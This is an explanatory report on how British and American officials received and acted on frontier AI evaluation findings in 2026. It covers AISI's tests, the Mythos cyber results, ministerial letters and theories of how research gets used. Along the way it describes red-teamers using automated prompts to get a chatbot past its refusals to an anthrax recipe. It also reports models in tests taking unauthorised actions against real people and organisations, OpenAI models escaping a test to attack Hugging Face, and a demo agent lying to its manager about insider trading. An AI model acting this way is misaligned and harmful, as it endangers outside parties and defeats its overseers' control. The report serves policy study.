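# How Government Officials Come to Trust and Act on Frontier AI Evaluation Findings

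## What do AI evaluation teams tell governments, and what counts as using a finding?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 2026. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Since 2023, several governments have set up or consulted evaluation teams, mostly out of concern that the models could help people mount cyberattacks or make chemical and biological weapons, or could act in ways that humans fail to control. The teams pass their findings to officials, which here means ministers, political advisers, civil servants, regulators and legislators.

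Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), one of the largest of these teams, tests models and informs ministers but cannot order anyone to do anything. What happens after a test therefore depends on whether officials believe the result and what they are able and willing to do about it.

### The main kinds of test

Capability tests are the quickest. A program gives a model a large set of questions and scores the answers. In one early example, the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute (2024), gave 101 microbiology questions to a series of models from 2021 to 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. The institute describes such tests as broad but shallow, and uses them to decide what its experts should examine more closely. A high score shows that a model knows the textbook answers, but not whether it could help someone in a laboratory.

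In red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and try to get past a model's safeguards. A New York Times report of May 2026, carried by The Indian Express, described four AISI experts asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused. The experts then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and the chatbot eventually produced a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. No developer claims that its safeguards are unbreakable, so officials learn from such a finding how much time and skill it took to break them.

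Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps people with a potentially harmful task. *Our First Year*, a late-2024 review by AISI's then director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, likens them to randomised controlled trials. The participants are representative users, such as novices or computer science undergraduates. In a simple version, one group of novices has only web search and another has web search and the model, and the uplift is the difference between their success rates. The measurement depends on having a comparison group. In an early project with the security firm Trail of Bits, AISI compared models with experts on the separate stages of a cyberattack, but had no group of people working unaided. Its conclusion that models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks therefore rested on the cyber experts' judgement.

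A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which a model attempts an attack from start to finish. The model works as an agent, taking a long series of actions with software tools instead of answering one question. In spring 2026, according to The Indian Express, AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network in far less than the 20 hours a skilled human hacker would usually need. End-to-end tests also show at which step a model fails. In 2023, an agent tested by METR, an independent research organisation, planned a phishing attack on a student volunteer and drafted the email, but failed to finish setting up an account to send it from.

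Officials also see demonstrations, which are easy to confuse with evaluations. A demonstration shows that something can happen, while an evaluation tries to establish how often or how well it happens, or what resources an attacker would need. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the AI Safety Institute showed politicians a simulated trading agent, built by the research group Apollo Research, that acted on an illegal insider tip 70% of the time and often lied to its manager about it. The institute said the summit material was meant to show a broad audience the state of the field, not to present robust research, and that one example in a toy environment can't support an estimate of how often such behaviour would occur in real use.

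### AISI's origin, size and legal position

Rishi Sunak, the Prime Minister who created the institute, traces it to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him that progress was surprising even them. He launched it at the Bletchley Park summit that November and placed it inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In February 2025 the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. DSIT's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, tied the institute more closely to the Home Office, the defence laboratories and the National Cyber Security Centre, and removed bias and freedom of speech from its focus. Whitehall has since gained a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, but the institute's website still listed it under DSIT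 at the end of November 2026.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is well funded by the standards of government science. It reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the Chancellor added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). CAISI, its American counterpart, gets about $10 million a year. But AISI is small compared with the companies it tests. Its pay below senior leadership tops out at about £145,000, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there.

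Developers choose whether to give AISI access to their models. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that AISI evaluates models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with the leading companies, and that it had tested more than 30. Accounts differ on how much the companies share. AISI claims privileged access to their approaches to development, while The Indian Express reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both can be true if the companies describe their methods in general terms but withhold the details. Still, an official who reads an AISI report should know that the testers worked mostly without inside knowledge of the models.

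AISI is not a regulator and does not license models. Its 2024 statement of approach says that its tests are not comprehensive, that it does not aim to designate any system "safe", that it provides feedback without warranty, and that developers remain responsible for their releases. Ilott and Leung also wrote that the tests are not "government safety certificates". So when a minister mentions that AISI has tested a model, listeners can infer very little about what the tests found.

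Ilott and Leung also reported in 2024 that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was still asking for the legal powers in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The gaps it lists in British safeguards include the lack of any statutory power to access models and the lack of a power to stop their development or release.

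### From the test to the minister

The developer is usually among the first outsiders to hear of a finding, and it has the most direct power to act. AISI's red team reports the faults it finds to the company, which tries to fix them and reports back. The company can also delay the release or go ahead with it. The testers can suggest a fix and test again.

The evaluation team next writes a technical report, often in more than one version. AISI publishes some of its results and withholds material that is commercially confidential or would be dangerous if misused. It gives fuller accounts to certain government agencies and companies. The public version can appear quickly. AISI released its findings on Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026.

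Civil servants and security officials then hear about the finding in a briefing, which restates a success rate on a cyber range as a statement about hospitals, banks or ministries. Some of these people can act within their own field. The National Cyber Security Centre can warn companies and advise them on defences. Regulators can enforce existing rules where a business uses AI, in medicine or finance for example, but neither they nor the Centre can hold back a model's release.

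An adviser has no legal power but has the attention of someone who does. In Britain, the route from AI evaluators to the prime minister is unusually short. In May 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and AI adviser to the then Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, so she could take AISI's results to him herself. AISI's directors can also write to the prime minister directly, as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) did that November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

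Ministers control money, government policy and the legislative programme, and they can press company heads in private or other governments in public. Some also have narrower legal powers. In a Commons exchange carried by Westminster Brief, a minister pointed to the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets the government bring unregulated chatbots within its scope. But ministers lack the power that a dramatic finding would seem to call for. In a June 2026 debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the Lords complained that Anthropic had released two models, Mythos and Fable 5, even though AISI had found ways round their safeguards. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both before launch, and described the government's advice to companies and regulators.

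Parliament could change this by passing a law. The Society for Computers & Law summarises the committee's proposal in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator would have authority to pause risky training and to delay or prohibit a release.

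### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

Whether officials "used" the Mythos finding depends on what "use" means, which people who study government have argued about for half a century. The classic treatment is a 1979 paper by Carol Weiss, an American scholar of research and policy, summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*. Weiss, who was writing about social research in American government rather than AI, distinguished seven meanings of use. Later writers usually compress them into three types: instrumental, conceptual and symbolic. Alkin and King (2016), in *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use*, trace the first two labels to Robert Rich and the third to Karin Knorr, both in 1977.

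Instrumental use means that a finding directly changes a particular decision. Weiss called this the problem-solving model, and Rich counted it only if the official could document specifically how they had used the knowledge. The advice that followed the Mythos tests is a fair AI example, if we accept the minister's account that the government gave it because of the risks the model posed. The advice was a modest step, which fits Weiss's view that single studies occasionally affect decisions directly, but mostly narrow, low-level ones.

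Conceptual use means that a finding changes how officials understand a problem without immediately changing a decision. Weiss called this enlightenment. Ideas from research gradually enter the way people talk about an issue, until nobody remembers the study. In October 2025, Narayan told Parliament that AISI's findings showed a clear upward trend in capabilities over 18 months, and that the government expected the trend to continue. He was describing the problem in terms that came from AISI's tests. Conaway, whose career has spanned research and education policy, thinks conceptual use is far more common than instrumental use. She cites Weiss's earlier observation that officials turn to research more to orient themselves than to find solutions.

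Symbolic use means that an official cites a finding to support a decision already made, or wanted for other reasons. Suppose a minister decides on a larger cyber-defence budget after a run of ordinary ransomware attacks, then cites the 32-step attack at the press conference. The finding is accurate and the budget may be wise, but the finding did not lead to the budget. Knorr described a second form, in which an official announces an evaluation to signal that something is being done while putting off action. Critics who say that the government relies on AISI's voluntary testing in place of a law are accusing it of roughly this. Proving it would take evidence of the ministers' motives, and frequent mentions of AISI do not show what those motives are.

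The types of use are not sharply separated, and one minister's use of a single result can shift between them, perhaps within a week. Alkin and King quote a set of examples from the social scientist Donald Pelz, writing in 1978, that also apply to AI evaluations. If a cyber-range result leads a minister to choose one policy over another, the use is instrumental. If she had already chosen and the result makes her more confident, the use is closer to conceptual. If she then reads the result out to a select committee to defend her choice, the use is symbolic.

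### Believing a finding and acting on it

All of this concerns what officials do, which is separate from what they believe. They may also accept some claims about a finding and doubt others. One official may accept that the model completed the simulated attack but doubt that it would succeed against a defended network. Another may accept that it would succeed but doubt that any measure open to Britain would help, since the developers are mostly American.

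Officials may be fully convinced by a finding and still not act on it. According to Weiss, a commissioned study directly settles a decision only in an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances". There must be a well-defined decision and people with the responsibility and jurisdiction to make it. The issue must depend at least partly on information. The research must fit the choice at hand, give clear and well-supported results, and arrive while the decision-makers are considering the question. They must understand the research, and it must not conflict with strong political interests.

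A pre-release AI test does not meet one item on her list. The obvious decision for it to inform is whether the model should go on sale, but that decision belongs to the company, and no British official has jurisdiction over it. Even a minister who believes every word of an AISI report cannot make instrumental use of it there. Counting blocked releases would therefore be a poor way to measure whether ministers trust AISI. They can show instrumental use only in the decisions they control, such as those on budgets, warnings, bills and diplomacy.

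Officials can also act on a finding without believing it. A minister who thinks a finding is probably overstated may still pay for a precaution because the harm would be very large if it were true, or because voters are worried.

### Four checks on whether a finding made a difference

Ministers and evaluation teams both have reasons to say that evaluation findings influence ministers' decisions. Four checks help to test such claims, though none is conclusive alone.

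*What came first?* A finding cannot have caused a decision that officials had already taken. For example, AISI's findings cannot explain its own creation, which by Sunak's account goes back to a conversation with company heads. AISI also briefs officials privately, so a minister may act on a result weeks before it is published, and the relevant date is that of the briefing rather than of publication.

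*Do official documents cite the finding?* A budget document, ministerial letter or regulator's notice that names a specific result is better evidence of use than general praise for AISI's expertise. But officials who use a finding only symbolically also cite it, usually more prominently. A missing citation proves little, because many of the findings are confidential.

One test of whether a government used a finding is whether its action fits the finding's content. If a team reports that safeguards against biological misuse are weak, and ministers then pay for better safeguards or for disease surveillance, the fit is close. A new data centre would be a poor fit. In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute published a test of career advice in which a model recommended diplomacy to a teenager with affluent parents 93% of the time, and to the same teenager with less affluent parents 13% of the time. When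 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute a year later, it told the institute not to focus on bias, a mismatch which shows that this finding did not prompt the decision.

*What else could explain the action?* Ministers also respond to elections, lobbying, newspaper stories, allied governments and actual attacks, and these tend to arrive together. The test is whether the official would probably have done the same without the finding, and often nobody can tell. Burnham took up AI safety in November 2026, after a letter from AISI had reached him within days of a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. In The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Tom Ough of UnHerd credits both the letter and the attack.

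## How did British ministers act on evaluation findings in 2026?

British ministers made three sets of announcements in 2026 that followed work by AISI. In April they wrote to business leaders after AISI tested a new model's hacking ability. In October the government promised procedures for AI incidents, about two months after AISI reported that models had acted against real people and organisations during its tests. In November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said he would put AI at the top of the G20's agenda. AISI's directors had written to him in a letter dated the day before. The link between AISI's findings and the government's actions is well documented for April and poorly documented for October. For November, the influence of the findings is hard to separate from that of a cyberattack on a government department.

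### April: the Mythos test and the letter to business

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. According to *Government publishes open letter to businesses*, a briefing by the law firm Wiggin, the model could find flaws in "every major operating system and every major web browser", and Anthropic gave it only to selected users, including AISI. AISI ran it on "The Last Ones", its simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

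With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result) runs from about 7% to 65%. AISI therefore had good evidence that Mythos could complete the attack, but only a rough idea of how often it would. Later tests suggest that the April result was not due to chance. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that a newer version of Mythos finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10, it also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no earlier model had solved. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

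AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its result could reach the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, without leaving the department. On 15 April, within days of AISI publishing the result, Kendall and the Security Minister, Dan Jarvis, sent an open letter to business leaders.

In their letter, *AI cyber threats* (2026), the ministers Kendall and Jarvis wrote that the most serious cyberattacks had for years depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals. They warned that new AI models were becoming capable of work that used to need rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software and writing code to exploit them. They cited AISI as the authority for this, and Wiggin quotes their statement that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any previous model. Tom Quinn reported for the news site Digit that they also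 credited AISI's testing with showing that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every four months. In February, AISI had estimated the doubling time at 4.7 months.

The advice that followed was mostly familiar. According to Cyber Exchange's *AI cyber threats* (2026), ministers first asked company leaders to take cyber security seriously at the top of the organisation. They pointed larger firms to the government's Cyber Governance Code of Practice and smaller ones to material from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, made a similar appeal in a letter to the Financial Times at the same time, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026).

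According to Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, the financial authorities also held a meeting, and the Chancellor told banks to prepare for a major security event. The government also introduced a Cyber Resilience Pledge for companies and £90 million in funding for smaller firms.

The ministers' warning went further than AISI's test results. On AISI's ranges, the model starts with access to the target network, and AISI was still building versions with active defences. In May, AISI cautioned that its evidence did not show how the models would perform against defended company systems. Criminals would also need access to such a model, and Anthropic was restricting access to Mythos. The letter therefore makes most sense as a warning about future attacks rather than a description of attacks under way in April. Companies can take months to improve their defences, so ministers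 had good reason to send it before anyone had tested the models against defended networks.

The open letter does well on the four checks. AISI's result came before it, and the ministers named AISI and repeated its comparison between Mythos and earlier models. The subject also fits, since a finding about attacks led to advice about defence. But the government already wanted companies to do what the letter advised, so the finding changed how urgently ministers spoke much more than what they recommended.

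It is harder to tell whether the £90 million was a response to the finding. It fits the finding, because smaller firms often have the networks most like AISI's range, with nobody watching for an intruder. But governments rarely find and approve that much money within days, so officials may well have planned some of it before they had heard of Mythos.

Even without AISI's result, ministers would probably have given some kind of warning, and they might still have written to business. Anthropic's own announcement was alarming enough to make headlines, and Wiggin presents the letter as a response to it. Ritchie ties the Chancellor's warning to the thousands of new vulnerabilities that Mythos had uncovered, which is different evidence from AISI's simulated attack. But AISI gave ministers a comparison they could vouch for themselves, which Anthropic could not. AISI had tested successive models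 from several companies and reported that Mythos was well ahead of all of them, so ministers could issue a warning in the government's own name without relying on a company's description of its own product.

### August to October: models acting outside the test

AISI's next major finding came from an accident in its own tests. On 25 July, models undergoing cyber security tests began taking actions on the real internet that nobody had asked for. AISI's researchers noticed three days later, after seeing unusual data transfers. They examined 122 test runs and found that in 10 of them the models had taken unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Most of the incidents involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the rest involved an OpenAI model. AISI described the incidents in a 35-page technical report and called the behaviour unprecedented, according to Philenews' *Τεχνητή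 Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek-language news report.

The 8% applies to a particular set of cyber security tests, so officials can infer little from it about ordinary use, in which people give the models quite different tasks. Still, the August finding was not open to an objection that an official could fairly have raised in April, that the network in "The Last Ones" was only simulated. In July the models had left the simulation and approached real people and organisations.

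The finding also reflected badly on AISI, whose staff had taken three days to notice. Ministers now had two separate problems. The models had done something dangerous without instructions, and a government laboratory had failed to contain them.

Because AISI was part of the department, ministers were answerable for the incident and had little need of press coverage to learn about it. Members of Parliament found it harder to get AISI's attention that summer. In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, that it had asked for a meeting almost two months earlier and had heard nothing definite until that week. AISI had then offered a date during the party conference recess, when members would be unavailable. The committee wanted the meeting for an inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce, and told him the evidence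 was central to it.

On 12 October, eleven weeks after AISI's researchers spotted the problem, the government promised in a speech to introduce procedures for handling AI incidents and to change the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. At about the same time, AISI published technical guidance on gaps in the training and evaluation of frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). The response was much slower than in April, but changes to a bill have to go through lawyers, other departments and Parliament, so they take longer than a letter signed by two ministers.

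The evidence that the August report led to the October promises is circumstantial. The promises came after the report and covered overlapping subjects, and the government promised procedures for AI incidents soon after having one. Its later account of the Bill does not strengthen the case. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which set out the case for the Bill on 1 December, cited the November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions as the reason for it and did not mention AISI's July incident. That omission is weak evidence about what ministers were thinking in October, because by December they had a more recent and more damaging example to use.

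The Bill is also only loosely related to the July problem. As Downing Street describes it, the Bill sets stricter security rules for health, energy, water and other essential services, extends them to data centres and to firms that manage IT for others, and sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious attacks. Those rules would help the government hear about an attack from its victim. But the July problem started with models under test, and Downing Street's description does not list AI developers or evaluation teams among the bodies the Bill covers. The promised incident procedures are more relevant to what AISI found.

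The October promises also had other possible causes. Shortly before AISI's report, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic had disclosed that three of its models had attacked three organisations during tests going back to April. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a committee asked the government what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face, whether they were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments from the companies were still enough. Those questions arose from OpenAI's disclosure, and they match the October promises at least as closely as AISI's report does.

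Public argument about AI was also growing. In September Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would threaten human survival within ten years. Asked about the subject in the Commons, Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, also asked him about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. AISI regained access in October, according to the blogger Zvi's *AI #190*.

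The government would probably have promised something about incidents even if AISI's own tests had gone smoothly, because so many similar events had happened within a few weeks. AISI's report may have made the promise easier to justify inside Whitehall, since officials could not treat the problem as limited to American companies. Nobody outside government can tell how much difference that made.

### November: the letter to the Prime Minister

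Just before Burnham took office in July, the journalist Rowland Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham and his team were not ignoring AI but did not see it as a priority in itself. The Financial Times, as quoted by The Week, later described the subject as "largely peripheral" for him at that point.

In the last week of November, a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to take some of its services offline. On Saturday 28 November, Burnham phoned Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind. AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote Burnham a four-page letter dated 29 November. AISI published it at his request on Monday 30 November, and he quoted from it that day when he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs that questions the Prime Minister.

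The directors were writing about the use of AI to build AI. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, explains that AI companies already have their models write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people set the priorities and judge the results. Better models can do more of this research, which in turn leads to better models. If the process ever needed no human involvement, researchers would call it recursive self-improvement. The directors told Burnham that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

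The business publication Inc. Russia described the evidence in the letter in detail. The directors drew on AISI's three years of research into advanced models, and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. At Anthropic, Claude did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the company's research involved AI to a significant degree, though Anthropic had not yet recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour working days every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. At the rates OpenAI charges its customers, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

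The directors' worry applies even without full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than a company's staff can check, the company has to give some of the checking to other AI systems, and a mistake those systems miss can end up in the next generation of models. Outsiders may not know this is happening, because companies use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them and may never release some of them. Developers also set their own limits on acceptable risk, and outsiders often can't verify whether they keep to them.

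The directors wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. According to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a summary of a German news report, they also knew of no method that could fully ensure that models always act as their developers intend.

They also said that progress might speed up considerably as early as 2027, but that they could not be sure when or by how much. Shortages of computing power or new training data could slow it down, as could the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. They acknowledged that many of their figures came from the developers' own internal estimates.

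In the Mythos evaluation in April, AISI counted how many times a model completed an attack that AISI had designed. In their November letter, AISI's directors made a forecast that relied largely on figures companies had collected about themselves. An AI company has reason to exaggerate to investors and customers how much of its research its models can do, and to play it down to regulators. The directors' judgement may still be sound, and few people outside the companies are better placed to make one. But their forecast, which drew the strongest response of the year, rested less on AISI's own testing than the April finding, which led to a letter to business.

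### What Burnham did with the letter

Burnham told the committee that AISI's directors "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. He also said that it was "not 'all doom'", as The Straits Times reported, and that he did not want to be alarmist.

Downing Street's account of the prime minister's evidence omits AISI's phrase about being highly uncertain. It quotes him as saying the world is "approaching a dangerous tipping point", though elsewhere the same release says only that the world "could be approaching" such a moment. He went further before the committee, saying "We're at the tipping point", according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. These are three different estimates of how close the danger is, all from the prime minister within about a day. Most people will have heard the phrase about the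 tipping point, which was in the headline of Self's report for Politics.co.uk, *Burnham* (2026), but few will have read the letter.

He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. A Cabinet committee is a group of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government, so departments can now settle their disagreements over AI through the usual process. Downing Street wants the committee to "unlock the opportunities" of AI as well as manage the risks.

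The larger promise was international. Britain holds the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham said he would use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He proposed four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
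- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Parts of this list closely match the letter. The directors had complained that governments learn late about models companies use internally, and Burnham asked for openness. He also asked for independent checks, after the directors had complained that outsiders often cannot check whether developers keep to their own limits. The directors had also told him that AISI would publish draft voluntary standards within weeks, on subjects including monitoring and the transparency of automated research. Downing Street then announced that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

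Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. By the directors' account, the acceleration they fear may have been under way for months by then. The compact also needs agreement from governments that do not share his view. President Trump, for example, wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

Burnham asked the AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but he did not announce a law on frontier models. One domestic critic, Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, argued in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should make transparency a condition of operating in the country instead of relying on the companies' permission.

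### The letter, the cyberattack and the calls

AISI's letter was one of several pressures on Burnham that week. Matching each measure to the pressure it fits helps separate their effects.

| Measure | Cause it fits best |
|---|---|
| G20 compact on human control of AI | AISI's advice, or the calls with company heads |
| International standards, to come from AISI | AISI's advice |
| Rapid review of every department's cyber defences | The DWP attack |
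| Amendment committing to a review of whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill should cover government services | The DWP attack |
| Cabinet committee on AI | Any of them |
| £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence | None of them, since the Budget came first |

The cyberattack is the strongest alternative to AISI's letter as an explanation for the Prime Minister's actions. It disrupted a public service and was in the news, so he would have had to respond whether or not AISI had written to him. Burnham told the committee that the attackers had used AI tools. Downing Street was more cautious, saying while investigations continued that the speed and nature of the attack suggested this. The authorities had not established who was responsible. Burnham also said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, a count that ITPro traces to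 reports made to the NCSC.

But the cyberattack on the benefits department probably explains why Burnham acted that week better than it explains what he said. Such an attack is a reason for better defences, backups and perhaps a spare bank account, which the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a few days later. It is not by itself a reason for a treaty on self-improving AI. Somebody other than the attackers must have raised the idea that AI might soon develop without human control.

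Burnham's calls with the company heads are harder to rule out. He asked Amodei and Hassabis what they were seeing in their own research, how worried they were about the pace of progress, and what governments should do. Either man could have told him about recursive self-improvement, and the calls took place the day before the letter was dated. Downing Street credits his view of the approaching tipping point to conversations with both AISI and the company heads "over recent days". He had therefore probably heard AISI's argument before he received the four-page letter, which would make the letter partly a written record of advice he had already taken in.

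AISI and the companies only partly confirmed each other, because AISI's figures on the automation of research came largely from companies, including Anthropic. If Amodei told Burnham on Saturday that Claude was doing much more of Anthropic's research, and AISI's directors told Burnham the same on Sunday, he had heard one piece of evidence twice. AISI's own contribution was the judgement of people who had spent three years testing models and had no product to sell.

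Public alarm had been building for longer. Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how fast AI had grown in importance as an issue since July. The Bank of England had warned about frontier AI models in the week before he gave evidence, and the NCSC had told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. Two journalists also suggested political motives. Andrew McDonald of Politico, quoted in The Week, thought Downing Street felt a need to "show that it has a grip on the issue". Robert Booth of The Guardian saw an attempt to present Britain as a power broker.

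Publishing the letter fits that reading, because Burnham could have kept it private if he had only wanted advice. He asked AISI to publish it on the day he was due before the committee, and then quoted it to the people questioning him. This is symbolic use, but the advice may also have persuaded him over the preceding days, and he may then have wanted the public to see why. The close match between the directors' complaints and his guardrails suggests that AISI shaped the content of his proposals, while the attack gave him a reason to announce them at once. Without AISI he would very likely still have ordered the reviews of cyber defences. AISI can most plausibly claim credit for the compact, although the company heads could have prompted some version of it.

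On 1 December, the day after he gave evidence, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved "Zero Energy", AISI's hardest cyber test so far, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and the test was solved the first time AISI used it. As in April, the network had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. AISI nevertheless described the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models had carried out original security research of a kind it had not seen before. The government's next announcement on the subject was its National Cyber Action Plan, due on 9 December.

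## How have officials in the United States used evaluation findings?

In 2026 American officials warned the largest banks about one AI model, forced two others offline for more than two weeks and persuaded OpenAI to restrict the release of a fourth. British ministers did nothing as forceful. As far as the public record shows, the findings behind the American measures came mostly from AI companies rather than from CAISI, the US government's testing body. During the same months CAISI lost two directors and stopped publishing its results. Much of this history comes from unnamed officials, and they disagreed about who should run AI testing.

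### CAISI's mandate and published work

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). News reports have used that name since at least 12 October 2026, and the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) used it in November. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Most of the events below happened while the center was still called CAISI.

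CAISI's mandate is to be the companies' main government contact for testing. According to NIST's May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with weakened safeguards so that its testers can measure what a model can do, not just what it refuses to do. CAISI also convenes a taskforce of national security experts from across government, who can join the tests and comment on them. In principle, its findings therefore have a direct route to the agencies that might act on them.

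Until mid-2026, CAISI also published some of its results. In September 2025 it compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with leading American ones, and reported that DeepSeek's were less capable and easier to manipulate into doing harmful tasks. Lutnick promoted the result as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. This use was largely symbolic, since the administration already wanted other countries to buy American AI. The evaluation came too late to explain the earliest federal restrictions on DeepSeek, since the Navy had told its personnel in January 2025 not to use the company's models, but it may have strengthened the case for later restrictions.

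### April: the warning to the banks

On 7 April the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of major banks to the Treasury to warn them about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's new model. They wanted the banks to know about the risk and take precautions, according to *Anthropic’s AI model scare sparks urgent US warning to bank CEOs*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times based on unnamed sources. Regulators class all the invited banks as important to the stability of the financial system. Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warn CEOs of cyber risks posed by Anthropic's AI model* (2026), which also relied on unnamed sources, added that most of the chief executives were already in Washington for other meetings. That made an urgent meeting easier to arrange.

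Bessent and Powell probably relied mainly on Anthropic. The company said it had discussed Mythos's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with American officials before the release. Both news reports attribute the claims about Mythos to Anthropic, and neither mentions a CAISI test or an intelligence assessment. CAISI had a testing agreement with Anthropic, so it may have briefed the Treasury privately, and intelligence agencies may have too. AISI's published test of Mythos can't have prompted the meeting, because it appeared several days later.

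The Federal Reserve could not check the claims by testing the model, Mythos Preview. It still had no access at least three months after the meeting, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews. Some of the banks had access and had begun fixing their own weaknesses.

Bessent also had a reason to listen that had little to do with how anyone had tested the model. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reported in June that banks feared an outage that would leave them unable to send money. Payments are more directly a Treasury secretary's responsibility than software flaws are. Warning the banks also took very little effort, so he could justify it even if he thought Anthropic might be exaggerating.

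Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic gave staff of a House committee separate classified briefings in late April.

### June: Amazon's finding and the Fable 5 shutdown

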